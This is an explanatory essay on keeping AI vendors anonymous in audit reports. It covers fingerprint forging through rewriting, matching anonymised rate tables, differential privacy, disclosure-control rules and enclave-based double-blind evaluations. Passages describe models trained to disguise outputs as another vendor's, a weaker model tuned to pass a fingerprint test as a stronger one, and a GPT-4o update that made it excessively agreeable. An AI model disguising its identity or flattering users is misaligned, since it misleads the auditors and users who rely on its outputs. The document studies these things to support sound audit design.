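*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily someone could do this on purpose. Small commercial models from Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI summarised the same news articles, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. Classifiers trained on such summaries identified the right model 85.9% of the time when the text was unaltered.

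The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite one company's summaries to pass as another's. The training used a separate classifier and separate documents, so the rewriting model had no access to the classifiers that would later test it. They tried all twelve combinations of source and target company.

The researchers counted a rewrite as hiding its source if the classifier attributed it to any other model, and as imitating the target if the classifier attributed it to the one model they had chosen. On average across the four kinds of document, 85.7% of rewrites hid the source and 60.8% imitated the target.

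With four candidates, a rewrite that hides its source will be attributed to one of the other three, so about a third of these rewrites should match any given target by chance. One older rewriting program that the researchers tested fits this almost exactly, hiding the source 61.3% of the time and matching the target 20.4% of the time. With the new method, about 71% of the rewrites that hid their source matched the chosen target, so the method was clearly steering them towards it.

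The best earlier method hit the target 33.1% of the time. The gap was just as large among rewrites that were equally faithful to the source documents, so the new method's advantage didn't come from distorting the summaries more. But the method's success varied widely. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with a success rate of 70% on news but only 5% on scientific papers. Success also depended on the list of candidates. When Yuan and colleagues added the open model Gemma to the classifiers' options for the news summaries, it fell from 70.2% to 41.4%.

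An auditor wants to hide the source of the answers but has no good reason to make them resemble another vendor's. If "Model B" complied with harmful requests and its rewritten answers look like Claude's, readers may blame Anthropic for another company's failure. That mistake would give the real vendor some protection, but Anthropic could not easily clear itself unless the auditor revealed Model B's real name.

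An auditor who always uses the same rewriting model can accidentally make the answers look like that model's. In the experiment by Kurian and colleagues, LLMmap identified the rewriting model as the source in 17.2% of tests with the best instructions. The researchers chose the rewriting model at random each time, so these false matches were spread over several models. With a single rewriter, they would all have been to the same model.

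A provider can also tune a weaker model to pass as a stronger one in a limited fingerprint test, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. An auditor who trusted the match could then publish results under the wrong model's name.

### Reducing answers to fixed categories

The strongest option is to discard the text and keep only a category, such as "hold the patient" or "discharge the patient". A classifier then can't use wording, tone, length or layout, only how often the model chose each category.

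A model's choice of answer may still identify it after the wording has been rewritten. Yan and colleagues asked models to choose a colour of the rainbow, 20 times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red every time, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time. Rewriting "I'd go with blue" as "Blue is my choice" doesn't hide the choice, and neither does replacing the sentence with a tick in a box marked "blue". Ten well-chosen questions of this kind, or forty of Parikh's one-word questions, are usually enough to identify a model.

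An audit's own categories weren't chosen to tell models apart, so they may reveal less, as Chae and colleagues' story selections did. A model's bias towards certain positions in the list can also help identify it, but an auditor can easily average out most of that bias by shuffling the options for every trial and publishing only the totals. Yan and colleagues deliberately kept the bias in their fingerprints by always using the same order.

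Merging categories removes more identifying information. If a report grouped red and blue as "primary colours", these four models would look identical. But the report could then no longer show that they prefer different colours, which may have been the finding.

### Why a faithful rewrite keeps the fingerprint

The same limit applies to any kind of rewriting. Let $M$ be the anonymous model, $Y$ its original answer, $R$ the rewritten answer and $C$ the choice or value that the auditor wants to record. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one thing reveals on average about another. If the rewrite is faithful, then

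$$I(M;C) \le I(M;R) \le I(M;Y).$$

The inequality on the right holds because the rewriter works only from the original answer, so it can't add information about which model wrote it. The one on the left holds because the rewritten text still contains the choice. A perfect rewriter could remove every trace of style and bring the middle term down to $I(M;C)$, but no lower, so if the choices identify the model, a faithful rewrite will too.

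The right-hand inequality requires the auditor to choose the rewriter without regard to the source, a condition that is easy to break. Kurian and colleagues break it with a seemingly prudent rule that no model rewrites its own replies, which makes the choice of rewriter depend on the hidden identity. Over many answers, an investigator who could recognise the rewriters might notice that one model never appears among them and infer that it is the source.

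A rewriter can go below the limit only by changing the choices. Suppose one model recommends discharging the patient in 80% of cases and a rival does so in 40%, and the rewriter reverses one recommendation in ten. The auditor would then record 74% and 42%, shrinking the difference between the models from 40 percentage points to 32. But the average evidence per answer for the true model would fall only from 0.33 to 0.21 nats, so an investigator would need about 1.6 times as many answers. The change would make the audit's results noticeably less accurate while adding little protection.

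Real rewriters also make some mistakes more often than others. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), language models rewrote people's personal stories. The rewrites were more alike in style than the originals, used the first person less and sounded more distant from the events. They also replaced explicit reasoning with brief interpretation. If an audit counts how often a model expresses warmth or explains its reasons, such changes might lead the auditor to report that several vendors have similar values when the similarity came from the rewriter. A cautious rewriter might also add a warning to a reckless answer, which would then pass when it should have failed.

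### Checking the meaning and the disguise

An auditor can check whether rewriting preserved the audited content by scoring the same answers before and after, without telling the scorer which version is which. Scoring some of the originals twice helps show how much of any disagreement comes from the scorer. The key measure is how often the recorded choice or value changed, calculated separately for each model because a rewriter may distort one vendor's answers more than another's. If the auditor compares 300 answers from a model and finds no changes, the true rate of change is probably below about 1%.

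A program can sometimes check whether a rewrite has preserved the original. When Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle computer code, they ran both versions on the same tests and discarded the 2% that gave different results. Advice about a patient has no such test, so somebody has to compare the texts. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), researchers told a model to reword a report but keep every claim and qualification. A judge then assessed whether the rewrite meant the same as its source, not whether its claims were true. An auditor could do the same, and could reverse a few recommendations to see whether the judge detects the changes.

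One judge may not be enough to tell whether a rewrite preserved the meaning, though. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators compared claims with versions reworded by a language model that had been told to preserve the meaning. They agreed that the meaning rarely changed but disagreed about which claims had changed. It is therefore safer for an audit to check whether the recorded category changed than whether the meaning did.

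To check the disguise, the auditor needs to do what a well-prepared investigator would: collect answers from the likely candidates, rewrite them in the same way as the audit's answers, and train an identifier on the results. The auditor should test the identifier on new questions, and on groups of answers as large as the ones the report will link to a single label. The auditor can also check which companies the identifier names when it is wrong. If most of the wrong guesses are the same company, the rewriting has started to make the answers resemble that company's.

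A second identifier, given only the recorded categories, shows how much rewriting could help at most. Suppose identification is correct 90% of the time from the original text, 70% from the rewritten text and 30% from the categories alone. Then the rewritten text still contains a good deal of removable style, and the auditor could try a stronger rewrite or leave the text out. If identification from the categories alone is already 70% accurate, better rewriting won't help, and the auditor would have to publish fewer or broader categories.

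## How much can a published report say before its anonymous labels fail?

Suppose an auditor publishes none of the models' answers, only a table of rates, such as how often each anonymous model put honesty before kindness. Each model's row is a value profile in much the same form as the fingerprints in Bruckner's study. A reader who measures the same rates on public models may be able to identify the model in each row.

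### Matching rows to vendors

The reader first profiles the likely models, using similar questions and the report's own scoring method, to make a second table with named rows. The reader then looks for the pairing of anonymous and named rows that fits best.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this on AI models' value rates, and the nearest evidence is about people. In *Where You Are Is Who You Are*, Naini, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2015) used records of where people made phone calls, which websites they visited and where they travelled in Beijing. They reduced each person's record to a row of frequencies, such as the share of calls made through each phone antenna. They then removed the names from one period's rows and tried to match those rows with named rows from another period.

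| Data | People | Columns | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 121 | 83,219 websites | 90.0% |
| Travel in Beijing | 154 | 1,024 map squares | 58.4% |
| Phone calls | 46,986 | 1,211 antennas | 21.1% |

The phone result is low mainly because the method had to distinguish between so many people; among 1,000 people, it matched 78%. The web result is high partly because most of the websites had only one visitor. When Naini and colleagues kept only the 60 most popular sites, they still matched more than half of 102 people.

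An audit has far fewer candidates than any of these datasets, which makes matching easier. But it also has fewer columns, which makes matching harder, as would two vendors' models resembling each other more than two people's browsing does. So the same method applies to AI models, but we can't assume the same percentages.

Matching all the rows at once works better than matching them one at a time. Suppose a report gives Red a refusal rate of 30% and Blue 36%, while the reader's own tests give vendor A 34% and vendor B 42%. Both rows are closest to A, but if the reader knows that each vendor appears exactly once, one of the rows must be B's. Pairing Red with A and Blue with B leaves gaps of 4 and 6 points, or 10 in total. The opposite pairing leaves gaps of 12 and 2, or 14 in total, so the first pairing is the better guess.

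In the Beijing data, matching everyone together was correct up to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for matching people one by one. Naini and colleagues point out that a person's privacy therefore depends partly on how much the publisher reveals about everyone else. The same should hold for vendors, so adding a row to an audit's table can make the existing rows easier to identify.

The reader may not know exactly which vendors are in the table. Naini and colleagues tested this problem with 5,000 anonymous and 5,000 named rows that had only 3,750 people in common. When they paired every row, 1,672 of the 5,000 pairs (33%) were correct. When they kept only the 3,750 best-fitting pairs, fewer were correct (1,340), but the share rose to 36%. Missing candidates evidently cause errors but don't make the method useless.

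There is some evidence that ordinary results tables contain vendor patterns. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the benchmark scores that explain as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum explained about half of the variation and reflected general ability. The second was higher for models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and maths. Its five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and its five lowest were all from OpenAI. However, this second sum was only borderline significant, and the researcher didn't try to identify any unnamed models.

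### How 26 small differences add up

As a hypothetical example, suppose a report gives a rate for each of 26 value categories, the number Huang and colleagues used for Claude's values. The auditor and the reader each run 1,000 trials per model. Two vendors' true rates differ by 5 percentage points in every category, for example 23% and 28%, and the categories are independent.

Both measured rates vary somewhat by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between them, is

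$$\sqrt{\frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{1000} + \frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{1000}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. The 5-point gap is about 2.6 times as large. If the reader had only this one rate and had to choose between the two vendors, the choice would be right about 93% of the time.

With all 26 rates, the reader can add up the gaps, counting each in the direction that the two vendors' profiles predict. The total gap is 26 × 5 = 130 points. Chance errors partly cancel, so the standard error grows only by a factor of √26, to about 10 points. The total gap is therefore about 13 standard errors, and the reader would practically never choose wrongly.

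Assuming the columns are independent makes the result look stronger than it would be in practice. An answer that expresses honesty may often express transparency too, and then the same chance errors appear in both columns. If the errors in every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.1 and all the gaps went in the same direction, the total would be about 7 standard errors instead of 13. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 3.6. Real vendors would also differ by more than 5 points in some categories and hardly at all in others.

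Rounding only partly hides the differences between vendors. If the auditor rounds every rate to the nearest 10 points, two rates 5 points apart still end up with different published figures about half the time. For example, 23% and 28% become 20% and 30%, but 16% and 21% both become 20%. The two vendors would therefore still differ in about 13 of the 26 columns. Two measurements of the same vendor would differ in only about four, where chance errors move a rate across a rounding boundary.

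A reader needs little information to identify a vendor. Picking one of twelve equally likely vendors takes log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half. Four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations, enough to give each vendor its own. A table with 26 columns can hold far more information than that, even after heavy rounding.

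### Giving several vendors the same row

An auditor can try to guarantee anonymity by making rows identical. A table is *k*-anonymous if each row matches at least *k* − 1 others. One way to achieve this is to group similar vendors, at least *k* to a group, and replace each vendor's rates with the group's averages. With twelve vendors in four groups of three, a reader who has only the table can do no better than guess among three vendors.

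When Naini and colleagues tried this on their data, they matched far fewer rows to the right person as *k* rose to about 10, but they could still match people to the right group about as often as before. If the models in one group of an audit comply with 60% of harmful requests on average, a reader who correctly places a vendor in that group has learned something damaging about it, which may be unfair if the vendor's own rate is lower.

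The cost depends on how similar the vendors in a group are. Naini and colleagues measured it as the share of the differences between rows that averaging removes. For a single column, this is

$$L = \frac{\sum_i |x_i - \bar{x}_{g(i)}|}{\sum_i |x_i - \bar{x}|},$$

where $x_i$ is vendor $i$'s rate, $\bar{x}_{g(i)}$ is the average of its group and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all vendors. If four vendors have rates of 10%, 12%, 40% and 42%, publishing averages for the lower pair and the upper pair removes only 7% of the differences. If the rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it removes half.

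But the same groups have to work for all 26 columns, and two vendors that flatter users equally often may refuse requests at very different rates. If the auditor formed new groups for each column, a vendor's combination of group averages might be unique, which would break the guarantee.

The groups also have to consist of different vendors. Three models from the same company are no cover for that company.

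### Hiding the vendor with random noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a publication can reveal even to a reader who already knows a great deal. Its usual purpose is to hide one person's record in a large dataset. Here the secret is the name of the vendor behind a row. A publishing method $M$ satisfies the definition if, for any two possible vendors $v$ and $v'$ and any set $S$ of possible published rows,

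$$P(M(v) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(v') \in S).$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no published row can be more than 2.72 times as probable under one vendor as under another. A reader who starts with even odds between two vendors can be at most 73% sure of either after seeing the row. If twelve vendors seem equally likely at first, the row can raise the probability of any one from 8% to at most 20%.

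An auditor can meet this definition by adding Laplace noise, which is random error with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, to each rate. The scale of the noise has to equal the largest total difference between any two vendors, divided by $\varepsilon$. In the illustration the total is 26 × 0.05 = 1.3, assuming that no two vendors are further apart than this. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in each rate has a standard deviation of

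$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{1.3}{1} \approx 1.8$$

on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. About two-thirds of the published rates would be wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and many would be negative or above 100%. Trimming those back to the nearest possible value wouldn't weaken the protection. But a true rate of 25% would then appear as exactly 0% or 100% about 70% of the time.

Differential privacy may be stricter than an auditor needs, because it covers even the least lucky outcomes. A weaker goal is to keep the reader from choosing correctly between the two vendors more than 73% of the time on average. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 21 points per rate achieves this. That is much less than 180 points, but still four times the 5-point differences that the report was supposed to show.

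Protecting an average doesn't work well either when there are so few vendors. One vendor out of twelve can move an average by up to a twelfth, or 8.3 points. Hiding its result with Laplace noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ would add an error with a standard deviation of about 12 points, even for a single column. In a survey of 10,000 people, the same protection would add about a hundredth of a point.

All of these methods hide a vendor by hiding the differences the report was meant to show. If a reader with good reference profiles can't tell vendor A's row from vendor B's, the rows can't show that reader how A and B differ. The auditor can publish less about each vendor, or try to prevent readers from building good reference profiles.

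### How statistical offices handle industries with few firms

Government statisticians have a similar problem. If they publish the total turnover of a region's mining industry and the region has only two mining companies, either company can subtract its own turnover from the total to get the other's. US federal statisticians published a report on such risks in 1978, and the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) is the current European guidance.

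The handbook's chapter *Magnitude tabular data* gives three common rules for deciding when a total is unsafe to publish. Let $X$ be the total and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the firms' contributions, from largest to smallest.

- Under the minimum frequency rule, a total is unsafe if it has too few contributors, usually fewer than three.
- Under the dominance rule, it is unsafe if the $n$ largest contributors make up more than $k$% of it, or $x_1 + \cdots + x_n > \frac{k}{100}X$.
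- Under the *p*% rule, it is unsafe if $X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}x_1$, because the second-largest firm could then estimate the largest firm's figure to within *p*%.

Ireland's statistics office uses the same three rules, according to Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*. The dominance and *p*% rules also appear in the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005).

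These rules apply to a production audit that publishes totals. Suppose six vendors' logs contain 1,000 harmful answers, with 600 from the largest contributor, 350 from the second and 50 from the other four together. Six contributors satisfy the minimum frequency rule. But the second vendor can subtract its own 350 and conclude that the largest had at most 650, only 8% above the true figure. With *p* set to 10, the *p*% rule would mark the total as unsafe to publish, because the other four vendors' 50 is less than 10% of 600. A dominance rule that only caps the largest vendor's share at 90% would allow publication.

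The handbook recommends the *p*% rule over a dominance rule for the two largest firms, because the dominance rule tends to suppress some totals unnecessarily. It also says that the office must keep the values of *p* or *k* secret. The same check works for an average, since anyone who knows the number of vendors can turn it back into a total.

Removing an unsafe figure isn't always enough. In one example from the handbook, an industry's total production is 56,600 million euros, and two of its three branches produce 47,600 million and 8,002 million. If the office leaves out only the third branch's figure, readers can find it by subtraction (998 million), so the office has to suppress a second figure.

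An auditor could make this mistake across two editions of a report. Suppose twelve vendors' models complied with an average of 20% of harmful requests last year, and the average rose to 22% after a thirteenth vendor joined. If the other vendors' rates hadn't changed, the new vendor's rate would be 13 × 22% − 12 × 20% = 46%.

Official business surveys in Britain can't publish a table that would disclose an individual firm's information unless the firm agrees in writing, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*. They also can't reveal the exact number of contributors to a total when there are fewer than five. The European handbook adapts the *p*% rule for firms that have given permission, so that it protects the largest firm that hasn't. An auditor could do the same if some vendors agree to be named. But publishing the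 overall average alongside named results for all but one vendor would reveal the last vendor's result.

The handbook also tells statisticians to combine all the branches of a company before applying the rules, because three apparent contributors to a total might be one firm. An auditor should likewise count vendors, not models or endpoints.

Business statistics are a good precedent for protecting totals, but statistical offices usually assume that a competitor knows only its own figure. Outsiders can test every public AI model, but they can't measure a mining company's turnover by questioning it. The handbook describes a closer case, in which 99 of the 100 firms in a total are on the stock market and publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those figures from the total to get the hundredth firm's. The handbook doesn't recommend suppressing every total with fewer than 101 firms, because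 a statistical office usually can't tell how many figures an intruder has.

An audit that averages eleven public models with one unreleased model has the same weakness. A reader can multiply the average by twelve, test the eleven public models, and subtract their results to estimate the unreleased model's rate. With 1,000 trials per model and rates of around 25%, that estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points. Rounding the published average to the nearest whole point would add up to 6 more points of error, because the rounding error is also multiplied by twelve.

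### What an auditor can still publish

An auditor who doesn't want to publish full rows has several alternatives, and each gives up something different.

| What the auditor publishes | What readers lose | What can still reveal a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Average over vendors | Differences between vendors | Subtraction, or an average close to 0% or 100% |
| Lowest and highest rate | The results in between | A vendor already known to be unusual |
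| Pass or fail | How close each vendor came to the limit | A test that only one vendor fails |
| Ranks | The size of the gaps | A familiar order of vendors |
| Fresh labels in every column | How one model's results fit together | A column in which the rates are far apart |
| Full rows, with secret test items | A way to check the results | A similar set of questions |
| Full rows, after the models retire | Timely information | Answers saved earlier, or open weights |

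Averages are the best choice for a report about general trends. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These figures show the trend without revealing any one vendor's results. But an average close to 0% or 100% reveals each vendor's approximate score. If four vendors pass a safety test 98% of the time on average, each must have passed at least 92% of the time.

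A range, such as "between 5% and 40%", shows readers that vendors differ, but it also reveals two vendors' exact results. If everyone knows that one company's models refuse far less often than the others, readers will attribute the upper figure to that company, rightly or wrongly. The auditor could publish the middle half of the results instead, but this would hide the worst vendor, which may be the one readers most need to know about.

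When nearly every vendor passes a test, the pass or fail marks reveal little about any vendor except one that fails. If one vendor in twelve fails, the marks give only 0.4 bits of information per vendor on average, but 3.6 bits about the one that failed, which is enough to distinguish it from the other eleven. A reader who finds a public model that clearly fails the same test has probably found the vendor.

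For example, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the AI industry body MLCommons, has a table of coarse grades for how safely 15 systems answered hazardous requests in Chinese. MLCommons replaced the systems' names with numbers because the benchmark was still in development. The grades run from Poor to Excellent, and "Good" covers anything from 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad answers as a reference system gave.

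| Type of system | Very Good | Good | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with added safeguards | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model alone | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The ten models rated Good are fairly hard to tell apart by overall grade and type of system. On average, those two facts give about 1.4 of the 3.9 bits needed to pick out one system from 15. But they are enough to single out number 6, the only Very Good model without added safeguards. MLCommons also grades each system on every type of hazard, and those grades could distinguish some of the ten.

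The page also lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that met the entry requirements but are missing from the results, so a reader can rule them out. For another unfinished benchmark, on attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, MLCommons's policy is to remove names and focus on models with open weights, which outsiders can test most freely.

Ranks don't show how far apart the vendors are, so they can make a trivial difference look important. They may also be easier to match than rates when the reader's test differs slightly from the auditor's. If the reader's harder questions raise every model's refusal rate by about 10 points, the rates no longer match the published ones, but the order stays the same. The vendors in Bosnjakovic's study kept a fairly steady order across many different faults.

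Using new labels in each column stops readers from combining columns. A model might be "Red" for honesty and "K" for refusals, so in the earlier illustration readers would have only 2.6 standard errors to work with instead of 13. But they also couldn't see whether the most honest model is the one that refuses most.

One column may still be enough to identify vendors. Suppose twelve vendors' rates are spaced 5 points apart, and each measured rate has a standard error of 1.4 points. Matching each published rate to the nearest named one would get about one row in eight wrong, but matching the two sets in order from lowest to highest would get only about one in fifty wrong. Fresh labels therefore work best in columns where many vendors have nearly the same rate, but readers also learn least from those columns about how vendors differ.

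A reader may also be able to work out which labels in different columns belong to the same model. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. The top model in one column is therefore quite likely to be near the top in another. Matching labels should be harder for value rates if models rank less consistently on them.

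Keeping the test items secret prevents readers from repeating the test exactly, but similar questions may be all they need. For its finished English safety benchmark, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. If the two sets are similar enough, a reader could estimate a model's official results quite well by testing it on the public prompts.

The illustration shows roughly how different the questions have to be. If changing the questions shifts each of the 26 rates by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total gap between the two vendors would still be about 4.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be 2.5, which would leave a reader choosing among many candidates much less certain. More trials wouldn't help much, because the shifts come from the questions and not from chance variation between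 trials. The drawback is that independent researchers can't check the results or look for flaws in the test.

Waiting to publish until a model retires works better, because readers can no longer test it, though someone may have saved its answers. Parikh found that models' favourite answers changed little over up to three months, so a profile collected shortly before retirement could still match an audit from the same few months. The saved answers would also have to be to questions similar to the audit's, because a list of a model's favourite cheeses is of little use for matching a table of its values.

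Delaying the report until a model is withdrawn can't keep an open-weight model anonymous, because anyone with a copy can still run it. The delay also makes the report much less useful to people who used the model while it was on sale. If the audit found that the model gave dangerous medical advice, they would learn this only after they had stopped relying on it.

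## Which arrangements protect vendor identity in a production audit, and when is naming better?

Suppose an auditor examines the customer-service assistants of eight businesses, each built on a different vendor's model. The report will show how often each assistant puts honesty before keeping the customer happy, with the vendors labelled A to H. Rounding or merging the published figures protects the vendors' identities only from readers of the report. Anyone who signs the contracts, collects or scores the conversations, or adds up the results could learn or guess which vendor is which before the report is published.

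### Signing the contract and keeping the key

The people who negotiate access have to know who the vendors are. The contract should therefore specify who else may know, for how long, and who can order the release of the names if, for example, a vendor disputes a result.

The auditor also needs a key, a list that matches labels with vendors. It is safest with someone who doesn't score answers, analyse results or write the report. This key holder should assign the labels at random, because alphabetical order or the order in which vendors signed would give readers a clue. Having a separate key holder lets colleagues do their jobs without seeing the names, though they may still recognise a model by its answers.

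The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar practice, in which AISI gives each main AI company one codename and each pre-release testing exercise another. It also divides its staff into groups, each with a named list of members and only the access its role requires. A permanent company codename is convenient, but anyone who decodes it once can decode every later document that uses it. Giving the company a new codename for each exercise would avoid this. AISI doesn't say how often its staff work out which company a codename refers to.

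AISI also designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before it gets access to a model. This helps in an anonymous audit because an analyst who later guesses the vendor has fewer decisions left to bias in that vendor's favour.

Besides the eight company names, the key holder should record each model's version, the dates of testing, and any known system prompt and settings. Without these details, even someone with the key may be unable to say a year later what "Model B" was. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a finding is useful only if later readers can tell which system it describes, and that a product name is often not enough. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days, but the model's name stayed the same throughout.

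### Collecting answers through one gateway

If the auditor questions the live assistants, the key holder can run a common gateway, a program that sends every question and returns only the text of the answer. It removes the model's name, token counts, timings, error messages and configuration details. Token counts helped to identify Ox Alpha, and timings can identify a model even in encrypted traffic.

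Some of this metadata could reveal the vendor even though it looks harmless. For example, OpenAI's older interface returns a code called the system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, so the code can't prove that a model has stayed the same. But two of the dated GPT-4o versions shared no codes with any other name in the survey, so an analyst who found one of their codes in the audit's data could look for it in replies from OpenAI's public service. OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer interface leaves it out.

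The options a service offers can also help identify its vendor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek could return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. An analyst who received probabilities for only some of the eight models could rule out several vendors at once. The gateway should pass on only what all eight services provide, and release the answers in batches so that their timing doesn't help identify the vendor.

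The gateway shouldn't change the assistants' instructions or reasoning settings, because the auditor would then be testing systems that no customer uses. Instructing a model to hide its name is also unreliable. When Cai and colleagues told three models that they were LLaMA from Meta, their answers identified them correctly much less often, but some still contradicted the instruction. One answer attributed the model's training to Mistral AI, "not Meta AI".

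A gateway can also make the audit easier for a vendor to notice, since all the questions come from one place. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising test questions as normal traffic by varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use. An auditor with a contract could get permission for this in advance without saying when the tests will run. AISI also asks companies to guarantee that they won't log its questions, but it has to trust them to comply.

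Nobody seems to have measured how much a gateway of this kind reduces identification. It removes the metadata but still passes on the text of the answers.

### Why live conversations are harder to anonymise

In a fixed test, all eight assistants get the same questions, so only the answers can distinguish them. In real logs, the questions differ too. An assistant may give its product name or repeat part of its system prompt. When it uses a software tool, such as a booking system, the log may record the tool's name. A customer may mention a shop, a city or an order number. If only one of the eight businesses sells flights, the words "boarding pass" are enough to identify that business, and a press release about its new AI supplier may then reveal the vendor.

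The auditor can replace names with neutral phrases such as "the company" and tool calls with descriptions such as "looked up the order", but White and colleagues could still link conversations with the same airline's assistant after masking names, places and currencies. Deleting whole topics would hide more, but it would change what the audit measures. If the auditor removed every conversation about a cancelled flight, the remaining ones might include few cases in which honesty was difficult.

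Another option is to collect suitable messages from all eight logs, mask them and send every assistant the same sample. The customers' messages would then no longer be a clue to the vendor, and the results would be easier to compare. But an airline's assistant will probably decline to discuss a broken laptop, so this works only for fairly general messages. It also works poorly for long conversations, because a real customer's second message depends on the assistant's first answer.

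Auditors may not get the logs at all. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists two relevant unsolved problems, which are getting access to records of how people use deployed systems and making audit results verifiable by outsiders.

### Scoring and adding up the results

Human raters should see each answer under a new random code. If a rater sees 200 answers marked "Model B" and one of them mentions its maker, the rater learns who made the model behind all 200. Separate codes limit the disclosure to that one answer. The key holder's software can group the scores by model afterwards.

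The same applies to an AI judge, which should score each answer in a new conversation so that nothing carries over. A judge can still recognise a vendor from a single text, as Claude Fable 5.2 did for almost every text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the study by Desai and colleagues. The auditor can measure how often this happens by asking a separate copy of the judge to guess who wrote a sample of the answers. Human raters can make the same guesses, but only after scoring, since the question would encourage them to speculate.

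The analyst needs to know which scores belong to the same model, so fresh codes don't help at this step. The analyst can work on a computer that holds only scores and has no internet connection, and a second person can check every total before it leaves that computer. This prevents the analyst from taking the data away and comparing it with public models. The analyst could still guess the vendor from memory, for example by knowing that one vendor's models refuse unusually often.

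### What trusted hardware can prove

Trusted hardware reduces how much everyone has to trust whoever runs a controlled computer. The chip creates an enclave, a protected area whose memory it encrypts with keys that the operating system never has. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware also signs a measurement of the software that the enclave loaded. The measurement is usually a hash, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if any part of it changes. In a step called attestation, outsiders can check the signed measurement before they send anything to the enclave.

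In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind and several partners had used an enclave to test a commercial model on secret questions. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from MLCommons's safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

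1. One side starts the enclave on a rented machine. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both sides request the signed measurement and check it.
3. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. A side can hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
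5. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve, and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that managed the exchange. An earlier trial with Anthropic and AISI in 2024 used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

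The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can keep an audit's questions from the vendor. This is useful because *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. But the pilot didn't try to hide the vendor's identity. The evaluators knew they were testing Gemini, and AVERI's staff read the answers to score them. In an anonymous audit, staff who read the answers could still recognise the model's style.

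The pilot also required a lot of trust in Google. Some of its code was proprietary, so the partners couldn't inspect it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own service verified the attestation. The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user, and here the cloud provider, Google, was also the company under test. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that current enclaves aren't designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine, so users have to trust the cloud provider to guard it.

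Speed is a smaller obstacle. Cai and colleagues found that the protection lowered Llama 3 8B's total output by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The pilot used a single H100 chip, and newer Nvidia hardware extends the encryption to several connected chips, which larger models need. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than computing. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on such evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

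An enclave can also prove that a published result came from a particular model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tests a model and publishes one overall result with hashes of the model and the test. A customer can later check that the model answering them has the same hash. Running Llama 3.1 8B in the enclave on an ordinary processor cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip.

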